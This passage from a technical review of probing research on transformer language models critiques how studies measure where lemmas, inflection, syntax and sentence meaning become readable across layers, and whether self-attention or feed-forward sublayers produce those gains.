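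Lemma accuracy falls with both linear and nonlinear probes. In BERT-Base, it fell 35 points with linear probes and 28 with MLPs. An earlier version of the study also used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their selectivity followed the same pattern as the linear probes' selectivity but varied more. The newest version keeps only the linear probes and the MLPs.

It also resolves a contradiction between the earlier text, which described MLPs as better on lemmas, and the analysis of the gap between the probes, which favoured linear ones. Li and Subramani now define this gap as a difference in selectivity. The MLPs are more accurate on lemmas in most English models at most depths, but they are also better at learning random labels, so the linear probes are more selective.

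At the last layer, however, the linear probe is often also more accurate. On Llama 3 8B it identifies 74.9% of lemmas there, and the MLP only 56.8%. The MLP can do worse because it has to compress each vector into 64 numbers before it chooses among all the lemmas. With 1,000 lemmas and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, the linear probe would have about 4.1 million weights and the MLP about 0.33 million. Neither family contains the other, so the gap in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of extra capacity. Li and Subramani assume it does when they attribute negative gaps to the MLP's additional capacity. The gap also doesn't establish their claim that lemmas become "increasingly non-linear" with depth. The MLP's advantage in accuracy grows through the first three quarters of BERT-Base, but in Llama it has turned into a large deficit by the last layer.

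### When the task is word identity

Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's accuracy on the control task's random labels, shown here for Llama 3 8B on English (in per cent, by depth):

| Task and labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, real | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Inflection, random | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| Lemma, real | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
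| Lemma, random | 86.7 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 63.2 |

At layer 0, selectivity on inflection is only 4 points, although accuracy is 91.2%. A quarter of the way up the model, selectivity is almost 52 points but accuracy is only six points higher, so nearly all of the increase comes from a fall in control accuracy. Individual word forms have become harder to recognise, but the few categories of inflection have not. This is good evidence that the later vectors group words by inflection.

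Probes can also predict inflection accurately when the language model has had little training. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, starting with one that was practically untrained, after a single training step. Accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly, whereas selectivity rose quickly. A flat, high accuracy curve could therefore be due largely to the probe and the spelling of the tokens.

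As explained earlier, even a model that represented every lemma perfectly would be expected to show the near-zero selectivity that Li and Subramani report for lemmas. Their Chinese results are an extreme case because Chinese words have hardly any inflected forms, which makes the real task nearly the same as the control task with different labels. A quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B's layers, the linear probe identified 98.3% of Chinese lemmas with a selectivity of 0.000.

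English lemmas have several forms, so selectivity can rise above zero if the vectors for *walk* and *walked* share something a probe can use. Selectivity is small but positive, at about 0.15 in Llama and 0.17 in GPT-2 XL. A clearer test would train the probe on *walk* and *walking* and test it on *walked*. A probe that had only memorized word forms would fail, so success would show that the vectors connect the forms of a lemma.

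Words that the tokenizer has split are also an exception to the description of lemmas as most accessible at the very bottom. The probe reads only the last piece of such a word, and that piece's layer-0 vector contains nothing about the others, so the model first has to combine them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's lemma accuracy rises from 54.1% to 94.3% over the first quarter of the layers in French and from 31.5% to 96.0% in Russian, then falls somewhat in later layers.

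### Short phrases and whole clauses

*Derivational Probing* (2025) examines whether different parts of syntax appear in a particular order across BERT's layers. It applies structural probes to cumulative mixes of the layers and computes an expected layer for different parts of the dependency tree. The "micro" parts are the links inside phrases such as the subject or object, and the "macro" part is the links from the main verb to its direct dependents. The study used 50,000 automatically parsed single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence patterns, the macro part had the highest expected layer, averaged over five random seeds. The paper interprets this as bottom-up construction, in which BERT builds phrases first and then combines them.

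Another possible explanation is that main-clause links emerge later because they tend to be longer. In *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes*, *spicy* is next to *dishes*, but *senators* is five words away from *avoid*. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes do worse on links between distant words. Comparing micro and macro links of the same length would separate the two explanations. The expected layer is also an average, so a few late improvements could raise it for the macro links, as described above.

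The paper also reports that BERT's success on subject-verb agreement depends on the layer at which the macro structure appears. But BERT-Base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 of 1,000 pairs, so the comparison includes only 16 failures.

### Meaning in newer models

If layers moved steadily from words to meaning, word identity should fade as meaning becomes clearer. Rizwan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and models trained to produce text embeddings. Their linear probe identifies a token by mapping its vector back into the model's input embedding space and finding the closest match. To measure meaning, they used standard benchmarks that either compare sentence vectors directly or train a light classifier on them. They compared each layer with the other layers of the same model.

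Scores on several of the semantic tasks, including classification and retrieval, also stagnated or fell about 40% to 60% of the way up, where words are hardest to identify, then recovered in later layers. The best semantic scores were usually in the last few layers, though often not in the very last one. This supports the idea that the meaning of a whole sentence is easiest to read late in these models, but not the idea that information about words is gradually replaced by information about meaning.

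Wording still mattered in those late layers. Rizwan and colleagues gave the models a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused most of the sentence's words but meant something else. Later layers more often placed the paraphrase closest to the sentence, but even models trained specifically for semantic similarity still often failed on the harder of the two datasets.

A rising curve can also come from something much simpler than meaning. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) trained linear and MLP probes on Llama 3 models to find rhetorically parallel passages in Latin sermons. The probes ranked candidate passages, and a perfect ranking scored 1. On the 16-layer model, the score rose from about 0.73–0.75 in the first three layers to more than 0.90 in the upper half. This rise need not reflect a late-emerging grasp of rhetoric, because a baseline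 that used only the distance between the passages in the text scored 0.984, more than any probe on the model's vectors. Combining the vectors with the distance raised the score only to 0.985.

McGovern and colleagues also tested a very abstract semantic task, matching stories with the same underlying plot or moral. The probes scored 0.33 to 0.35 at every layer, so no layer was particularly good for the task.

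Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to tell idioms such as *bite the bullet* from ordinary sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes did best in layers 12 to 16 (97.5% accuracy). In Gemma-3-1B, they did best at layer 0 (85%), and accuracy fell almost to chance in later layers. They conclude that the two models organise linguistic information in fundamentally different ways. But the dataset had only 40 sentences, so the two best results amount to 39 and 34 correct answers. The probes also read only 15 coordinates per layer, selected for large variance rather than relevance to idioms, so the information in Gemma may have moved to other coordinates. The baseline used shuffled labels, which cannot rule out that the probes recognised words typical of each type of sentence.

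### Which parts of the order survive

The most consistent finding is that surface information is easier to recover from early layers. In BERT, both single-layer scores and GridLoc's attention weights show this pattern, and lemmas become harder to identify towards the top with both linear and MLP probes. In newer models the decline is uneven, and words split into several tokens are an exception at layer 0.

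Grammar scores also improve most in the first few layers under two different measures. Tenney and colleagues used cumulative scores, while Kunz and Kuhlmann measured local gains by supplying each probe with the previous layer. Without an untrained network for comparison, it is uncertain how much of these gains depends on training.

The evidence for the finer order, from tags to trees to coreference, is much weaker. The expected layers show this order clearly, but the ranking of the gains does not. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments, the order of the simpler tasks differed between BERT models for different languages. The layers associated with the tasks also differ between BERT and XLNet or ELECTRA.

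Each of these changes removes the boundary between grammar and meaning in BERT, where the best layers for the two kinds of task overlap almost completely. In larger models, sentence meaning does seem easiest to read from the later layers. But in tests by Rizwan, McGovern and their colleagues, word overlap and position were enough to outperform the vectors or skew their results. Researchers would need to show that the later layers' advantage remains after accounting for both factors before calling those layers semantic.

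## Did self-attention or the feed-forward layer do the work?

A layer may make a property easier to read through self-attention, its feed-forward sublayer or both. As before, x_i is the vector that enters the layer at position i, a_i is the vector after self-attention adds its output, and h_i is the vector after the feed-forward sublayer adds its output. Comparing probes on x_i and h_i measures the effect of the whole layer. A researcher also has to examine a_i to separate the effects of the two sublayers.

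### What each sublayer can add

The feed-forward sublayer reads only a_i, so h_i is a function of a_i. By the data processing inequality,

I(Y; h_i) ≤ I(Y; a_i)

for any label Y. The feed-forward sublayer therefore can't raise the mutual information between the vector and the label. It can still raise usable information, because a restricted probe family may be able to do more with h_i than with a_i.

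Self-attention also reads the vectors at other positions, so a_i is not a function of x_i alone. The inequality then gives only

I(Y; a_i) ≤ I(Y; x_1, …, x_N)

Attention can raise the mutual information between the vector at position i and the label, up to the amount that all the vectors it attends to jointly contain. It can also make the label easier to read.

The XOR example shows how the two steps can combine. Suppose one word's vector contains a random bit a, the next word's vector contains an independent random bit b, and the label is a XOR b. Attention copies a into the second word's vector, and the feed-forward sublayer then adds the product ab to the same vector. The table tracks the second word's vector, with all amounts in bits.

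| State | Contents | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_i | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a_i | a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h_i | a, b, ab | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole gain appears at the feed-forward step with a linear probe but at the attention step with an MLP probe. A researcher who used only one of these probes would credit the wrong sublayer or, at best, only one of the two that contributed.

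The feed-forward sublayer can't bring new words into a vector, but it can change how much each word already mixed in contributes. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) found such effects in both bidirectional and left-to-right models. The feed-forward sublayer therefore also affects how context is represented, rather than handling only single words and leaving context to attention.

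### After the first attention sublayer

In theory, attention may be able to raise the mutual information only once. Nikolaou and colleagues show that two prompts get different vectors by setting a single attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first word on which the prompts differ. This takes only one head in one layer, which suggests that a vector already identifies its whole visible context after the first attention sublayer. If so, no later attention or feed-forward sublayer can raise the mutual information, and any later gains are in how accessible the information is.

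The sublayers still differ in how they can make a property accessible. After one layer, the vector for *cabinet* in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* may contain information about *keys* that is too weak for any practical probe to detect. A later attention head can copy a clear "plural" feature that the model has by then computed at *keys*, whereas the feed-forward sublayer can only use what is already in the vector for *cabinet*.

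A left-to-right model can't use later words when it computes the vector for *keys*, so neither self-attention nor the feed-forward layer can add anything there about the head of *keys*, *are*, beyond what the opening of the sentence predicts. A low probe score there would therefore not mean that attention had failed. A probe that also reads the vector for *are* has access to both words.

### A comparison that would separate them

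A claim about one sublayer needs probes on all three states, each conditioned on the state before it:

attention gain = Perf([x_i; a_i]) − Perf([x_i; 0])

feed-forward gain = Perf([a_i; h_i]) − Perf([a_i; 0])

The researcher measures both gains with linear and MLP probe families, then repeats the measurements with random weights in the sublayer under study and trained weights everywhere before it. The researcher rescales the random sublayer's output to the usual length so that it is neither too small nor too large relative to the residual stream. This control matters for both sublayers because either can raise a probe's score even with random weights.

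| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Attention raises both scores | Attention brought in evidence that neither probe could get from x_i |
| Attention raises only the MLP's score | The evidence arrived, but a weighted sum can't yet use it |
| The feed-forward sublayer raises only the linear score | It put evidence already in the vector into a simpler form |
| The feed-forward sublayer raises both scores | It did a computation that the MLP probe had not managed to learn, without bringing in new information |
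| A random sublayer gains as much as the trained one | The gain needs mixing or extra non-linear features, but not that sublayer's training |
| Neither score rises | The sublayer made nothing more accessible to these probes, though it may do other work |

As with any conditional score, the score of each state alone belongs next to these gains.

Some models don't have all three states. As Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, explain, Pythia runs its two sublayers in parallel, so that

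h_i = x_i + Attention(x_i; x_1, …, x_N) + FeedForward(x_i)

A researcher could still add the attention output to x_i and probe the sum, but Pythia never uses that sum, so its feed-forward sublayer can't use the attention output from the same layer. The inequality for h_i and a_i also fails here, because x_i may not be recoverable from the sum. Gemma suits the comparison better because it runs the sublayers one after the other.

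### Probing a sublayer's output by itself

None of the studies discussed here makes the full comparison. A common shortcut is to probe a sublayer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. Li and Subramani did this for attention by averaging the outputs of all the heads in a layer. In the middle layers, their probes identified roughly 20% to 40% of lemmas from these averages, compared with 60% to 90% from the residual stream. They identified inflection 70% to 100% of the time from both, with consistently higher accuracy from the residual stream.

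Li and Subramani suggest that attention mainly gathers context, while the stream, including what the feed-forward sublayers add, preserves information about the word itself. This is plausible, but the stream also contains the word's original embedding, from which a linear probe can already read most lemmas and inflections. The stream's higher score therefore does not show what the feed-forward sublayers contribute, and Li and Subramani did not probe those sublayers' outputs separately.

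Averaging the heads probably lowered the attention scores too. A transformer normally concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by a matrix with separate weights for each head's coordinates. The fifth coordinate of one head has no particular relation to the fifth coordinate of another, so averaging can mix features that the model keeps separate.

Even a perfect measurement of the output would not show what attention added. Let the label y and another feature n be independent random bits. The table lists two things attention might do to one coordinate of the stream, along with the information about y that a linear probe can use.

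| Attention's effect | Stream before | Output | Stream after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an unrelated feature | y + n (0.5 bits) | −n (0 bits) | y (1 bit) |
| Erases the label | y (1 bit) | −y (1 bit) | 0 (0 bits) |

In the top row, attention fetches n from another position and subtracts it. The attention output contains no information about the label, but subtracting n doubles the information the probe can use. In the bottom row, the output predicts the label perfectly because it cancels the label. An output can also repeat what the stream already contains. This may explain much of the high inflection score, since heads often attend to the word they are updating.

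### Before and after the feed-forward step

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at eight points inside every layer of nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The probes classified whole texts, for example by topic or sentiment, using the average of each text's token vectors. The 24 tasks covered 31 languages.

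In eight of the nine models, the best score came from LN2, the normalised copy of a_i that goes into the feed-forward sublayer. The layer's output, h_i, never gave the best score. At 60% of the models' depth, LN2 scored 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points higher than the same layer's output in every model.

The feed-forward sublayer appears to have made these properties harder to read, but normalisation may account for some of the difference, because LN2 is normalised and h_i is not. LN1 in the next layer is a fairer comparison because it is a normalised copy of h_i. Odonnat and colleagues also probed LN1, and in those eight models the best LN2 score was higher than the LN1 score at every layer. The feed-forward step after the best LN2 therefore did not make the tasks easier for a linear probe, and probably made them slightly harder.

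The data processing inequality did not guarantee this result, even apart from the choice of probe, because it applies to the vector at one position and these probes read an average over positions. A feed-forward sublayer changes each vector before the averaging, so it can preserve distinctions that averaging would otherwise destroy, or cause averaging to destroy more of them. The results may differ for properties of individual words, such as part of speech.

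*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different property, whether a model is about to copy text from its context. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes placed after self-attention consistently outperformed probes placed after the feed-forward sublayer, and the scores peaked at layer 14. If both sets of vectors come from the residual stream, the attention steps must account for the rise towards layer 14, because the score drops at each feed-forward step. The paper's hypothesis was that attention would carry the signal, because heads that find and repeat earlier text are a known mechanism for copying.

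### Replacing the attention weights

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, ran an experiment close to the randomised control. They replaced the attention weights in frozen models and trained MLP probes on the resulting vectors from all layers. One replacement gave each head its average weights over many texts, so the head still moved information between positions, but its weights no longer depended on the sentence. Another let each token attend only to itself.

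The table gives their results for the smaller RoBERTa. The scores for parts of speech and names are F1, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how well the probe separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Attention weights | Parts of speech | Names | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
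| Average for each head | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Mostly the token itself, less with distance | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Only the token itself | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

When positions exchange no information, tagging loses only 6 points, and using the average attention weights recovers all 6. Tagging apparently needs only information from neighbouring words, regardless of where they are in the sentence or what they are. The average weights also recover 34 of the 37 points lost on names, but only 27 of the 43 lost on grammaticality, a task that depends more on which words the model relates to each other.

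About 90% of the average weight patterns concentrated on the token itself or its neighbours, which helps explain why they worked so well. Replacing the attention weights with these averages left the rest of each head as trained, including the matrices that determine what it copies. Later layers also received vectors unlike those in training, and this mismatch may account for some of the lost points. Hassid and colleagues point out that better constant weights might reduce the drop in scores.

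### What removal shows that a probe cannot

Removing an attention sublayer makes a_i equal to x_i, so probing immediately after it would add nothing to the comparison of the two. Researchers can instead measure the effect of removal in later layers or in the model's predictions, which can show whether the model depends on the sublayer's output.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this by changing the vectors of earlier tokens. When three 32-layer models answered questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", replacing those vectors with random ones in roughly the top 30% of layers did not hurt accuracy. Replacing them in much lower layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. Replacing the vector for *Italy* with one for *France* changed the answer to *Paris* in the lower layers but had no effect in the top third. By then, the last position apparently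 already contained the information needed to answer.

The models could often do without attention in the top layers too, but not on every task. In single-digit arithmetic, skipping attention from any layer onwards reduced a model's performance to chance. On questions about a paragraph, Mistral-7B needed updated vectors for the earlier tokens until almost the last layer. A late gain on a simple factual task may therefore come mainly from processing within one position, but this may not hold for other tasks.

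For grammar, *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) zeroed individual attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks while a model transformed sentences. It attributes 65% of the total effect to the feed-forward blocks and 35% to attention. These shares don't measure how much information each kind of sublayer added. If two heads write the same feature, removing either one alone may change little, so the measured effect of both would be small. A layer has many heads but only one feed-forward block, so this method could easily underestimate attention.

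Any removal may also cause general damage, so it needs its own baseline. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, removed the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that responded most strongly to a grammatical contrast. Accuracy in choosing the grammatical sentence fell by an average of 7.61 points across seven models, ranging from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. Removing a random 1% lowered accuracy by an average of 1.68 points. Self-attention and the feed-forward layer both write to the same coordinates, so this experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

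Solinsky and Pakhomov made more specific changes using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a short list of features. They applied these to the separate outputs of Pythia-70m's attention and feed-forward sublayers. Removing "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, such as *is* instead of *are*. But some features that marked plural nouns didn't affect the verb, and a probe for number could have used those too. One feature in the fifth layer's attention output influenced the verb only when other words came between the verb and its subject. Tests using only sentences like *The keys are on the table* would have missed that effect.
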